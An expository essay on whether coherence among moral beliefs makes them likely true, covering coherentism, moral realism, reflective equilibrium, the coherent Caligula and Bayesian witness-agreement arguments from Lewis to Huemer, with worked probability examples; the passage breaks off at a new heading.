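# Whether coherence among moral beliefs makes them more likely to be true

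## What is coherence among moral beliefs, and why might it seem a sign of truth?

A set of beliefs is consistent when they can all be true together, and coherent when they also support or explain one another. People commonly take coherence as a sign of truth. A detective trusts a theory of the crime more when the evidence fits together, and a moral philosopher trusts a theory of justice more when its principles match the verdicts people reach about particular cases. Coherentism, a position in the theory of knowledge, holds that beliefs are justified by this kind of fit, rather than by a privileged class of beliefs on which the rest depend. Whether the fit also makes moral beliefs more likely to be true is a separate and harder question, and the answer depends on what moral truth is and how people come by their moral beliefs.

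### Consistency, support and explanation

Suppose Maria believes three things:

- It is wrong to read a friend's diary without permission.
- It is wrong for an employer to listen secretly to the staff's private phone calls.
- People are entitled to decide who learns about their private lives.

Her brother Tom shares the belief about diaries and also believes that rich countries ought to admit more refugees and that courage is a virtue.

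Both sets are consistent, but Tom could give up any one of his beliefs without weakening the other two. Maria's third belief is a principle that supports her other two by explaining why reading the diary and listening to the calls are wrong. Each act takes a decision away from the person whose life it is. The two verdicts in turn give her some reason to accept the principle. They also support each other, although neither explains the other, since someone who learns that secret listening is wrong has some reason to suspect the same of secret reading.

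Philosophers have tried several times to make this idea precise, as *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1934, A. C. Ewing required every belief in a coherent set to follow logically from the others taken together. Maria's set fails that test, because verdicts about diaries and telephones do not entail a principle about private life in general. In 1946, C. I. Lewis required only that each belief become more probable if the rest are assumed true. Maria's set plausibly passes this test, and Tom's does not.

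Laurence BonJour thought no single relation was enough to make beliefs coherent, and in 1985 he proposed five criteria. A coherent system must be logically consistent. It is also more coherent the more probabilistically consistent it is, so a person's beliefs are less coherent if she believes both that an act is wrong and that it is very probably not wrong. More and stronger inferential connections between beliefs make a system more coherent. A system is less coherent if it divides into subsystems with few links between them, or if it contains anomalies it cannot explain. Maria would have such an anomaly if she also felt sure that it is wrong to read the diary of someone long dead, who has no decisions left to make.

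BonJour largely left open how to combine the criteria when one system has more connections and another has fewer anomalies. The criterion about connections also favours large systems merely because they have more room for connections, though dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs could fix this. Later writers have looked for coherence measures, formulas that compute a single degree of coherence from the probabilities of the propositions in a set.

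Much recent work on rationality uses a weaker notion, on which a set of attitudes is coherent as long as it is not incoherent. By that standard Tom does as well as Maria. Fogal and Risberg, in *Coherence and Incoherence* (2025), argue that some sets are neither coherent nor incoherent. The beliefs that it is raining, that if it is raining the streets are wet, and that the streets are wet fit together. If the last is replaced with the belief that the streets are not wet, they clash. The beliefs that it is raining, that a dropped egg will break, and that Washington is the capital of the United States neither fit together nor clash. Fogal and Risberg compare coherence with pleasure, which is more than the absence of pain. On their account, some attitudes in a coherent set support others, some attitudes in an incoherent set oppose others, and a neutral set has neither support nor opposition.

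Defenders of the thinner notion can reply that there are two legitimate kinds of coherence, a weak kind that requires only that beliefs not conflict and a strong kind that requires positive fit. Even then, the strong kind needs its own account, and it is the kind people have in mind when they are impressed by how well the parts of a moral outlook fit together.

Worsnip, in *Coherence*, makes a related distinction between formal and substantive notions. Believing both a claim and its negation is a formal clash, which we can recognize without knowing what the claim is about. Substantive fit depends on content and circumstances. The belief that the cat has muddy paws fits the belief that the cat has been outside, unless the owner knows that there is a tub of mud in the kitchen. We can find a contradiction among someone's moral beliefs without taking any moral position, but deciding whether a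 verdict about diaries supports a verdict about phone calls requires a view about which features of the two cases matter morally, and people disagree about that.

### Justification, truth and moral realism

Coherentism is a theory of when a belief is justified. The coherence theory of truth makes the much stronger claim that a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with a certain set of propositions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* illustrates the problem with this theory using the proposition "I am a coffee cup", which coheres well with the propositions that I am not a human, that I am in the kitchen cupboard and that I weigh seven ounces. Present-day coherentists usually don't endorse the theory. Many of them think truth is correspondence to the facts, which allows a belief to be justified but false.

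In *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory*, Sayre-McCord defends a coherence theory of justification for all beliefs, including moral ones, but denies that the mere coherence of our views gives us reason to think them true.

The size of the gap between coherence and truth depends on what makes moral claims true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realists as holding that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of these claims are true. Some accounts add that the facts are independent of what anyone believes or feels about them, and this addition is what matters for coherence. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, calls such facts stance-independent, roughly because a complete account of them need not mention anyone's attitudes, actual or hypothetical.

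Constructivists reject that independence. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describe a version on which torture is wrong because the belief that it is wrong belongs to a coherent set of moral beliefs. On this view, coherence indicates moral truth because moral truth consists in coherence. At most, people who hold the view must ask whether their present beliefs, which are not yet fully coherent, resemble the set they would end up with. Few people accept the view, partly because the wrongness of torture does not seem to depend on anyone's beliefs, and partly because torture could then be wrong for one person and not for another.

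According to moral realists, whether torture is wrong doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, a set of moral beliefs could be coherent and still mistaken. Critics of coherentism raise this as the isolation objection, arguing that coherence is internal to a set of beliefs and so need not connect them with the facts.

### Reflective equilibrium

Both realists and their opponents use coherence as a working method in ethics. John Rawls gave the method its standard description in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from considered judgments, the moral judgments they make when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain. They then look for principles that would account for those judgments, and when a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which case judgments, principles and background theories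 fit together after these revisions. A narrow equilibrium matches principles to initial judgments with only minor corrections, while a wide one also takes in rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from philosophy, psychology or economics. Kauppinen and Hirvelä illustrate the method with an imaginary inquirer, Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just and compares her beliefs with one another at every step. She sets aside her belief that the American economic system is unjust, because she suspects that it comes from envy. A roughly utilitarian principle would fit her belief that taxes should provide a good life for everyone, but it conflicts with her belief that hard work deserves a reward. She settles on a principle closer to Rawls's own and narrows her belief about taxes to cover only education and healthcare.

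The prominence of reflective equilibrium partly explains why coherentism is more popular in ethics than elsewhere. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, about 24% of 950 philosophers accepted or leaned towards coherentism as a general theory of justification. The figure was 34% for reliabilism, on which justified beliefs come from reliable processes, and 25% for non-reliabilist foundationalism, on which some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, coherentism is probably widely accepted only in moral epistemology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* reports that reflective equilibrium is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and that most interpreters read it as coherentist. Sayre-McCord traces the recent appeal of the coherence theory directly to the method, though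 he adds that a person can use the method and think that something else justifies the resulting beliefs.

Coherence also seems attractive in ethics because there are few alternatives. A foundationalist about ordinary objects can point to perception, but nobody sees or touches wrongness, and Sayre-McCord grants that moral beliefs seem to have at best a tenuous connection to experience. Foundationalists in ethics usually appeal to self-evidence or intuition instead, but some people find incompatible views equally obvious. This same weak connection to experience, however, makes it less clear what could link a coherent moral outlook to independent facts. Some realists still accept coherentism. David Brink's defence of moral realism includes a chapter titled *A Coherentist Moral Epistemology*.

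### Agreement and probability

The best reason to expect a link between coherence and truth comes from the example of witnesses. When several people who have not spoken to each other tell the same story, their agreement would be a strange coincidence if they were all guessing or lying, because they could have told so many different false stories. Lewis used this example, and the reasoning can be stated exactly in probability theory.

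The prior probability of a claim A, written P(A), is its probability before some piece of evidence arrives. The conditional probability P(A | E) is the probability of A on the assumption that E is true. Odds compare the probability of a claim with the probability of its denial, so a probability of 1/5 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Bayes's rule, in its odds form, gives the effect of evidence E on the odds of A:

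P(A | E) / P(not-A | E) = [P(A) / P(not-A)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | not-A)]

In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If E is a report that A, the likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if A is true divided by its probability if A is false. The rule follows from the equation P(A | E) = P(A) × P(E | A) / P(E) and the same equation with not-A in place of A. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E).

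Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 20% chance that the last bus has left. A stranger at the stop says that it has. If strangers say this 60% of the time when the bus has left and 20% of the time when it has not, the likelihood ratio is 3. The report therefore raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, and the probability from 20% to about 43%. Then a second stranger, equally reliable, says the same without having heard the first. The odds rise to 9:4, a probability of about 69%. Together the two reports make it more likely than not that the bus has left, though neither would have done so alone.

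The example assumes that the reports are individually credible and independent. A report is individually credible when it alone raises the probability that its content is true, meaning its likelihood ratio is above 1. Reports are independent when, given the facts, one report does not change the probability of another. If the newcomer merely repeats what the first stranger said, the newcomer would say it whether or not the bus had left, so the odds stay at 3 to 4. Independent reports may still tend to match, and usually will if both strangers are responding to the same bus.

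To carry this over to ethics, we can treat a person's holding a moral belief as the report and the content of the belief as the claim. One obstacle is that philosophers widely regard basic moral truths as necessary, meaning true in every possible circumstance, and the usual rules give a necessary truth a probability of 1 before any evidence comes in. Kauppinen and Hirvelä mention the natural reply that the probabilities can represent the perspective of someone who does not yet know which moral claims are true, and for whom a necessary truth may be far from certain. Maria's beliefs also differ from one another in content, whereas the strangers' reports repeat one another, and much of the support between her beliefs passes through a principle. Any calculation must therefore allow for how strongly the contents bear on each other, as well as how credible and independent the beliefs are.

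The problem becomes practical when AI systems give moral verdicts. Suppose a hospital gives two such systems several hundred moral cases and has no answer key. A handful of principles accounts for nearly all of one system's verdicts, which stay the same when a case is reworded. The other system rules against reading the diary but in favour of listening to the phone calls, with no apparent principle to explain the difference, and some of its verdicts flip when the staff rephrase the question. If moral truth does not depend on what any person or machine concludes, is the system whose verdicts fit together better also more often right?

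## Could a fully coherent set of moral beliefs still be false?

Moral realists have to answer yes, since on their view moral truth does not depend on what anyone believes. People who press the isolation objection go further and argue that coherence is not even evidence of truth:

1. Whether a set of beliefs is coherent depends only on how those beliefs bear on one another.
2. If moral realism is true, whether moral beliefs are true depends on facts that hold independently of what anyone believes.
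3. The way beliefs bear on one another gives no reason to think that they match independent facts, unless something also connects the beliefs with those facts.
4. So if moral realism is true, the coherence of a set of moral beliefs gives no reason, on its own, to think that they are true.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a realist who treats coherence as a sign of truth must reject a premise or find something that connects moral beliefs with moral facts.

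Premise 1 is close to a definition. But if there are independent facts about which features of a case matter morally, then whether Maria's beliefs really support one another depends partly on those facts, and coherence is not purely internal. This does not help Maria much, because she can judge which features matter only by consulting her other moral beliefs. She can therefore check only whether her beliefs seem to her to support one another, and someone with perverse ideas about which features matter will find that his own beliefs fit together just as well.

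Premise 3 also needs a small qualification. A person who finds a contradiction in her moral beliefs knows that she has made a mistake somewhere, but if she finds none, she knows only that she has not made that kind of mistake.

### Rival systems and the coherent Caligula

The alternative systems objection, a companion to the isolation objection, is that for any coherent system of beliefs, there are conceivably others that are equally coherent and incompatible with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if coherence were enough for justification, the beliefs in each of these systems would be justified for anyone who held them, and coherence could hardly indicate which were true.

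Suppose Maria's neighbour Victor believes that it is fine to read a friend's diary, that employers may listen secretly to their staff's private calls, and that nobody is entitled to decide who learns about their private life. Victor's principle accounts for his verdicts as neatly as Maria's accounts for hers, and at most one of the principles is true. The probabilities of systems that exclude one another cannot add up to more than 1. So if a system's probability depended only on its degree of coherence, *n* equally coherent systems that exclude one another would each have a probability of at most 1/*n*.

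Philosophers mostly discuss a more extreme case than Victor's error about privacy, that of an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. The case goes back to Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999). This Caligula values torturing people for fun. He makes no factual errors, his aims do not conflict, and he chooses effective means to them. Pointing out that his victims suffer would not refute him, because he knows they do and enjoys it. Sharon Street, who has written about him at length, groups him with other coherent eccentrics, such as a person devoted to counting blades of grass.

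Some philosophers doubt that a cruel person's values could be fully coherent. Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, argues that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to basic moral requirements, so a cruel person's values must conflict somewhere. Street denies that practical reasoning by itself commits anyone to much. Folke Tersman offers a different argument for coherentism. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, report his view that a high enough level of coherence makes it virtually impossible for one person to be justified in believing a claim while another is justified in denying it. They add that his argument depends on assumptions about how closely beliefs hang together, which would need close examination.

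Even if a fully coherent Caligula is possible, it doesn't follow that he is as likely to be right as anyone else. Street has compared the search for independent moral truth to a lottery in which the coherent outlooks are the tickets, but we give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how the draw works. Nothing similar requires a realist to give Caligula's outlook the same odds as Maria's. Most people would put its probability close to zero, though they would do so because they find cruelty abhorrent, not because they have found his values incoherent.

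### Making moral truth consist in coherence

Constructivists avoid the isolation objection by denying that moral facts are independent, and Caligula first became famous as a problem for them. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains that, in Street's constructivism, all facts about reasons consist in what follows from the standpoint of someone who already takes some things to be good, required or worthless. Someone who judges that she must get to Rome at once has a reason to take a plane, even if she does not realise that only a plane will get her there in time, because her judgment commits her to the necessary means. By the same reasoning, Caligula has reason to torture people. Street accepts this result, but adds that hardly any actual human being could have such perfectly coherent attitudes, and that the result might seem less shocking if we could picture Caligula's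 psychology in full.

Some philosophers explain moral truth in terms of coherence. W. V. Quine thought that ethics must make do with a coherence theory of truth because it has no observations to test its claims against. Dorsey (2006), in *A Coherence Theory of Truth in Ethics*, sets out what such a theory would look like and argues that it would not make moral inquiry absurd. Ryan (2000), in *Coherentist Naturalism in Ethics*, argues that the right thing to do is whatever corresponds to the largest and most coherent set of a society's moral values. According to Ryan, we would not know how to interpret the claim that the right thing might be repugnant to all our shared moral values. Realists think we do understand this claim, since someone raised where everybody approves of slavery can wonder whether everybody is mistaken.

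Coherence theories of moral truth avoid the isolation objection because they leave no gap between coherence and truth, but a realist can't accept them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, such theories hold that the truth conditions of a proposition consist in other propositions. When those are the propositions that some person or society believes, moral truth depends on belief, which realists deny.

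A realist might try to keep the view that coherence makes moral beliefs true by choosing a better set of beliefs, such as those that a perfectly informed and coherent inquirer would hold. But if torture is wrong because the inquirer would believe it wrong, moral truth still depends on someone's attitudes, although hypothetical ones. If instead the inquirer would believe it wrong because it is wrong, the view is realist, but coherence no longer explains what makes the belief true, and we need some other reason to expect a coherent inquirer to get it right.

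Constructivism may still be true. Hopster argues that constructivists of Street's kind can account for the apparent objectivity of moral talk at least as well as realists can. But the view has difficulty with people whose judgments are incoherent. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a diner who judges both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. On Street's account, neither counts as a genuine judgment because the two conflict, so the diner seems to have no reason to choose either dish, even though both are cheap and nourishing.

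### Could intuitions do the work of perception?

Realists who hold that moral facts are independent of our beliefs need something that connects our moral beliefs to those facts. BonJour once thought that coherentists could supply such a connection for beliefs about the physical world. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on Bonjour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, reproduces a passage in which BonJour accepts that an adequate theory of justification must include an argument that people who follow its standards are at least likely to arrive at truth.

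BonJour's argument relied on "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which a person does not infer from other beliefs and which seem to come from outside. For example, someone opens a cupboard and at once believes that there is a cup in it. She can justify this belief by appealing to others she holds: that it arose spontaneously, in good light, and that beliefs of this sort have usually been true. Under BonJour's Observation Requirement, a system can justify beliefs only if it contains spontaneous beliefs and the further belief that they are likely to be true. The requirement is meant to rule out invented systems. A man who thinks there is an elephant in his kitchen will keep forming spontaneous beliefs to the contrary whenever he goes in, and he will have to explain away more and more of them. If a system stays coherent for years while taking in new spontaneous beliefs, BonJour argued, the best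 explanation is that it roughly matches the world.

BonJour later gave up the argument. Susan Haack had pointed out that the requirement is ambiguous. If a system only has to include the belief that some of its beliefs come from experience, a fictional system can include that belief too. If some of the beliefs must really come from experience, justification depends on something besides coherence. BonJour (1997) conceded the point in *Haack on Justification and Experience*. He had claimed that people could not live by an invented system, because the spontaneous beliefs it predicts would not occur. But to notice which beliefs do occur, a person needs direct awareness of her own mind, and a coherentist may not appeal to that. BonJour still expected the correct theory to have a large coherentist component.

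A moral realist need not be a pure coherentist, so she can accept this and ask whether moral intuitions provide input from the moral facts. Intuitions resemble perceptions in some ways. Someone who learns that a nurse has been stealing a patient's painkillers may believe at once that this is wrong, without inferring it from anything. Intuitions can also conflict with a theory that a person finds attractive. Many people drawn to utilitarianism still can't help believing that it would be wrong to kill one healthy person and give his organs to five patients. So a moral outlook does not simply produce intuitions that confirm it, and people who test theirs against new cases may have to revise it.

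But it is much harder to show that moral intuitions come from the moral facts. A person who spontaneously believes there is a cup in front of her can check by reaching for it. To check how often a kind of moral intuition has been right, she has to rely on other moral beliefs. The cup also helps to explain why she believes it is there, whereas philosophers disagree about whether wrongness ever explains a belief that something is wrong. Upbringing and emotion may explain such beliefs well enough, and some philosophers suspect that natural selection shaped our intuitions without regard to moral truth.

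Moral input also varies with the person who receives it. The man who believes in the elephant sees the same empty kitchen as everyone else, but Caligula, watching a victim suffer, presumably has the spontaneous belief that this is splendid. If he also trusts such reactions, his system satisfies a moral version of the Observation Requirement as well as Maria's does. When an intuition conflicts with someone's theory, that is good evidence that she did not get it from the theory, but she may still have learned it from her parents.

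### Is reflective equilibrium enough?

Defenders of reflective equilibrium can admit all this and still recommend the method, as long as they don't claim too much for it. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath think critics have often held the method to the wrong standard. The method can be a good one even if someone could use it faultlessly and reach a false conclusion, or two people could use it and disagree. A scientist with misleading evidence can reason well and accept a false theory, and two scientists with different evidence can reasonably accept incompatible theories.

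Kelly and McGrath think the method of reflective equilibrium is too weak. They imagine a person whose considered judgments include the conviction that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment concern only the circumstances in which someone judges, so this person might meet them all. He could then adjust his principles and his other judgments without making a mistake and reach equilibrium still holding the conviction. Kelly and McGrath think his belief would still be unreasonable, because he had no good reason for it to begin with. A defender could admit only starting judgments that it is reasonable to hold. But then much of the justification would come from whatever makes those judgments reasonable, which the method does not explain.

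Norman Daniels has defended wide reflective equilibrium, in which background theories offer some protection against bad starting points. To prevent circularity, he requires that the judgments supporting the background theories be different from those the principles are meant to fit. D. W. Haslett objected that this amounts to holding some judgments back in order to present them later as new support. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), replies that the constraint only stops people from counting the same judgment twice.

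Background theories can correct mistakes. Beisbart and Brun give the example of the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of reds at roulette makes black more likely. Someone's judgments about particular bets might all fit this idea, but he will have to give it up if he has good reason to accept probability theory. The random killer is harder to correct. He may have all his facts right, in which case psychology and biology need not conflict with his moral beliefs. A background theory about what persons are owed might conflict with them, but it needs support from moral judgments, and the only ones he can consult are his own and those of other people, whom he may think mistaken.

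In Knight's radical version of reflective equilibrium, people must examine views from inside and outside their own society and seek out experiences that might offset the biases of their upbringing. For example, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. This would probably expose many prejudices, although Knight admits that some could survive even the fullest reflection.

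Knight also denies that the method relies on coherence alone. Two packages of principles, judgments and background theories could each be internally coherent yet contradict each other, with no relevant considerations outside them. If a person accepts one of them after full reflection, coherence cannot explain why that package is the justified one for her, since the other is just as coherent. Her belief in it is what favours it. Knight concludes that considered judgments serve as foundations, though fallible ones that she may later revise, and that coherence adds further justification by connecting them.

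Richard Brandt objected that firm moral convictions might be no better than fictions, and asked, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" Knight answers that believing a moral claim after careful reflection is at least weak evidence for it. One of his reasons is that moral subjectivism could be true, in which case believing the claim would help make it true. A convinced realist cannot use that reason. Knight's other reason is that removing distortions such as bias and faulty inference may bring people closer to the truth and presumably does not lead them away from it. That may be true of most people, but if someone starts with moral beliefs like Caligula's, clearer thinking might only make his cruelty more systematic.

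Knight says a realist can treat reflective equilibrium as a way to justify beliefs rather than to arrive at truth. On this view, any belief in the equilibrium may be false, but it remains reasonable to hold as long as no alternative is more plausible.

Beisbart and Brun loosen the method's connection to truth further. They think it provides the justification we need to understand a subject through a theory, and they allow accuracy to be weighed against other aims. For example, a moral theorist might prefer a principle that is easy to apply over one that is slightly more accurate. They also accept that there may be several equilibria, and compare this to quantum mechanics, where rival theories each do better by some standards and worse by others. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does little to show whether coherent moral beliefs are probably true.

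Beisbart and Brun argue that the method of reflective equilibrium does not imply coherentism. Following Nelson Goodman and Israel Scheffler, they hold that coherence can increase credibility but cannot create it. At least some of the beliefs in an equilibrium must therefore be credible for reasons other than their fit with the rest. They think that people can usually tell which of their beliefs have this credibility, and that anyone who is not a sceptic has to assume so. This is a large assumption for moral beliefs, since Caligula would also say that he could tell which of his were credible. Beisbart and Brun add that only a formal analysis could establish how much credibility the beliefs need before coherence can raise it to the level that justification requires, but they assume that a modest amount is enough.

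## Can agreement among moral beliefs create credibility that none has alone?

Probability theory has a close counterpart to Goodman and Scheffler's idea that coherence can increase credibility but not create it. The debate began in 1946, when Lewis imagined rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One report may do little to confirm the story, but together the reports can make it highly probable, even if it was improbable to begin with. Lewis compared chance agreement on a false story to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a huge lot.

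Lewis insisted that each report must have some credibility of its own. He argued that if remembering an event gave no reason at all to think it had happened, no amount of agreement among memories would provide one. Philosophers call this position weak foundationalism, the view that some beliefs have at least a little credibility apart from coherence, which coherence can then increase.

BonJour, while he was still a coherentist, thought that Lewis had misread his own example. He argued that as long as the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if we know the witnesses are habitual liars. If he was right, a moral realist could point to a large number of independent moral intuitions that agree, without having to show that any single one is credible.

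### The proof for two reports

Let A be any claim, and let E1 and E2 be two reports that A is true. In the reconstruction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the dispute is about whether three conditions can hold together:

- **Conditional independence:** P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A), and P(E2 | E1, not-A) = P(E2 | not-A). The two strangers at the bus stop met this condition.
- **No individual credibility:** P(A | E1) = P(A), and P(A | E2) = P(A).
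- **Credibility from agreement:** P(A | E1, E2) > P(A).

Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that agreement among moral beliefs cannot create credibility that none of them has alone. The proof needs only Bayes's rule and the assumption that all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Since E1 does not change the probability of A, it does not change the odds of A either, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The same goes for E2.
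2. If A is true, the probability of getting both reports is P(E1 | A) × P(E2 | E1, A). By conditional independence, this equals P(E1 | A) × P(E2 | A). The same holds with not-A in place of A.
3. The likelihood ratio of the two reports together is therefore the product of their separate likelihood ratios, which is 1 × 1 = 1.
4. So the two reports together leave the odds of A where they were, and P(A | E1, E2) = P(A).

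The argument extends to any number of reports, since multiplying by 1 a thousand times changes nothing.

In this proof both witnesses say the same thing, but coherent beliefs usually differ in content. In James van Cleve's example, someone seems to remember a commotion in the night and the smell of a skunk, and now finds the rubbish bin knocked over. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) extends the result to such cases. Helen says that Robert, a robbery suspect, has a gun, and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. The two claims support each other. But if each witness responds only to the fact he or she reports on, and neither report alone changes the probability of its own content, then the two reports are equally likely whether both claims are true, only one is, or neither is. Hearing both therefore does not make it more probable that Robert is an armed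 professional criminal. By the same reasoning, Maria's verdicts about the diary and the phone calls could support each other and still give no reason to think that both are true.

### Ten intuitions about a diary

Suppose we start by giving a probability of 0.3 to the claim that it is wrong to read the diary of someone long dead. Ten people then think about the case separately, and all have the intuition that reading the diary is wrong. How much their agreement should change the probability depends on the likelihood ratio of each intuition.

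| Chance of finding it wrong if it is wrong | Chance of finding it wrong if it is not | Likelihood ratio of one intuition | Likelihood ratio of all ten | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.19 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

When both chances are 0.6, ten people will all find the act wrong only about six times in a thousand. But their agreement is equally unlikely whether the act is wrong or harmless, so it isn't evidence for either. The chances could be equal if people's feelings about the dead came entirely from customs that had nothing to do with the moral facts.

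If people have a 0.6 chance of sharing an intuition when it is true and a 0.5 chance when it is false, one person's intuition raises its probability only from 0.30 to 0.34, but ten people's raise it to 0.73. Every further report raises the probability if the reports are conditionally independent and each has a likelihood ratio above 1. So Lewis was right about both the power of agreement and its limits. He also thought that we need not know how credible the individual reports are, because weaker ones just have to agree more extensively. If the chances were 0.51 and 0.50, it would take about 92 people agreeing to raise the probability as much as these ten do. But someone who has only ten intuitions to go on does need to know roughly how credible they are.

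If people have a 0.6 chance of condemning the act when it is harmless and a 0.5 chance when it is not, their agreement in condemning it makes it very probable that they are mistaken. A realist who appeals to agreement therefore has to rule out both useless intuitions and intuitions that lean away from the truth.

### Liars with many lies to choose from

BonJour was partly right about habitual liars, because a witness can lack credibility in more than one sense. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of them Smith. Several witnesses, each as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, all name Smith without conferring. Suppose truth-tellers always name the culprit and liars pick one of the nine innocent suspects at random. Each witness then has a 1/2 chance of naming Smith if he is guilty and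 a 1/18 chance if he is not, a likelihood ratio of 9. One accusation raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%.

On Roche's reading, BonJour meant that a witness has no credibility if what the witness says is as likely to be false as true, and negative credibility if it is more likely to be false. Agreement among such witnesses can still make their claim probable. If each witness had only a 30% chance of being a truth-teller, one accusation would leave Smith probably innocent, but three would make his guilt about 86% probable. This is consistent with the theorem because each accusation alone raises the probability of guilt above its initial 10%.

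For a single accusation to have no effect, each witness must be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Tomoji Shogenji has explained why agreement among such witnesses has no effect either. The probability that three of them are all truth-tellers is 0.001, and the probability that they are all liars is 0.729. If Smith is innocent, three liars would all accuse him only once in 729 times, so the probability that all three witnesses are liars and accuse him is also 0.001. Their agreement is therefore as likely if Smith is innocent as if he is guilty.

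Moral questions often have only two possible answers, which leaves only one wrong answer. Suppose we have no idea whether someone's intuitions are reliable, and we treat them as equally likely to be always right or always wrong. An intuition then deserves some weight if the question has ten possible answers, but none if the question is just whether reading the diary is wrong. So a realist can't make yes-or-no intuitions credible just by saying that we don't know how reliable they are.

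Roche mainly argues that coherentists can accept the theorem. They deny that any belief is justified without support from other beliefs, but they need not deny that someone's holding a belief can raise the probability that it is true. In BonJour's example, Norman is a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power, and he comes to believe through it that the President is in New York. An observer who knew about Norman's power should think the President is probably there. A coherentist can still say that Norman's belief is unjustified, because nothing else he believes supports it.

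In *Why Bayesian Coherentism Isn't Coherentism*, McGrew (2015) agrees that the theorem does not bear on the dispute between coherentists and foundationalists, since both can allow single beliefs to confirm other claims. McGrew thinks the approach leans towards foundationalism anyway, because it assumes that the reports have occurred.

This is a good defence of coherentism as a theory of justification, but it does not help a realist who wants coherence to show that her moral beliefs are true. She still needs those beliefs to be connected with the moral facts, as Norman's beliefs are with the President's whereabouts.

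### Huemer's change of mind

Huemer no longer thinks that his proof refutes coherentism. Huemer (2007), in *Weak bayesian coherentism*, derived a condition under which agreement between two sources can raise the probability of a claim even though neither source is credible alone. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, which summarises a paper of the same title from 2011, he explains that he had made independence too strict. The purpose of the condition was to exclude witnesses who copy one another. What a coherentist needs is only that, once the first witness has asserted A, the second is more likely to concur if A is true than if it is false:

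P(E2 | E1, A) > P(E2 | E1, not-A)

If E1 has a likelihood ratio of 1, the ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio of both reports together. So whenever the inequality holds, agreement raises the probability of A.

Agreement between two witnesses can create credibility that neither report has alone, even if neither witness copied the other. Suppose two witnesses would accuse Smith whether or not he was guilty. If he is guilty, both saw him and will correctly report the colour of his coat, which was equally likely to be any of ten colours. If he is innocent, each independently picks one of those colours at random. The first witness says that Smith did it in a green coat. The chance of this was 1 in 10 whether or not he is guilty, so it doesn't make his guilt more probable. Then the second witness says the same. The chance that both would say green is 1 in 10 if he is guilty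 and 1 in 100 if he is innocent, so their agreement raises the odds of his guilt tenfold.

*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy 2013) shows that the impossibility results do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details like this one. The witnesses have not conferred, but their reports are not conditionally independent, because if Smith is guilty, hearing "green" from one makes it certain that the other will say "green" too. Lewis required independence only on the supposition that the story is false, and these witnesses meet that requirement. His definition therefore allows agreement to create credibility that no report has alone, which he thought impossible.

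Even so, each witness's statement on its own raises the probability of its full content, that Smith did it in a green coat. If the probability of his guilt starts at 0.3, the probability of this fuller claim starts at 0.03, and one statement raises it to 0.3. The matching colours are evidence only because the colour of a guilty man's coat affects what these witnesses say. Similarly, two strangers with different upbringings might accept the same unexpected exceptions to a rule about privacy. Their agreement would support the exceptions only if people were more likely to agree on them when they are correct.

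Huemer noticed a further difficulty. Suppose neither E1 nor E2 alone changes the probability of A, but the two reports together raise it. The probability of A given E1 is a weighted average of its probability given both reports and its probability given E1 without E2. That average equals the prior, so if the probability of A is above the prior given both reports, it must be below the prior given E1 alone without E2. The same reasoning, applied to cases without E2, shows that the probability of A must be above the prior when both reports are absent. Two people's failure to find an act wrong would then be evidence that it is wrong, which no coherentist wants.

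He avoids this by changing what it means for a report to lack credibility. On his revised condition, a report doesn't change the probability of A when the other report is missing: P(A | E1, not-E2) = P(A) and P(A | not-E1, E2) = P(A). This condition and his weaker independence condition can both hold while agreement raises the probability of A, and it no longer follows that joint silence supports A.

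But under the revision, the first report still has individual credibility in the original sense. Suppose A keeps its prior probability when only the first report occurs and becomes more probable when both occur. Before we know what the second witness will say, the probability of A given the first report is a weighted average of these two cases, so it is higher than the prior.

Huemer had also seen that a set of conditions must be more than consistent. In his 2006 review of Olsson's *Against Coherence*, he wrote that it was no clearer how coherentists could justify the weaker independence condition than how they could justify the original assumptions. He still finds coherentism implausible, though he does not think probability theory alone refutes it.

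### Can coherence reveal that a report was credible?

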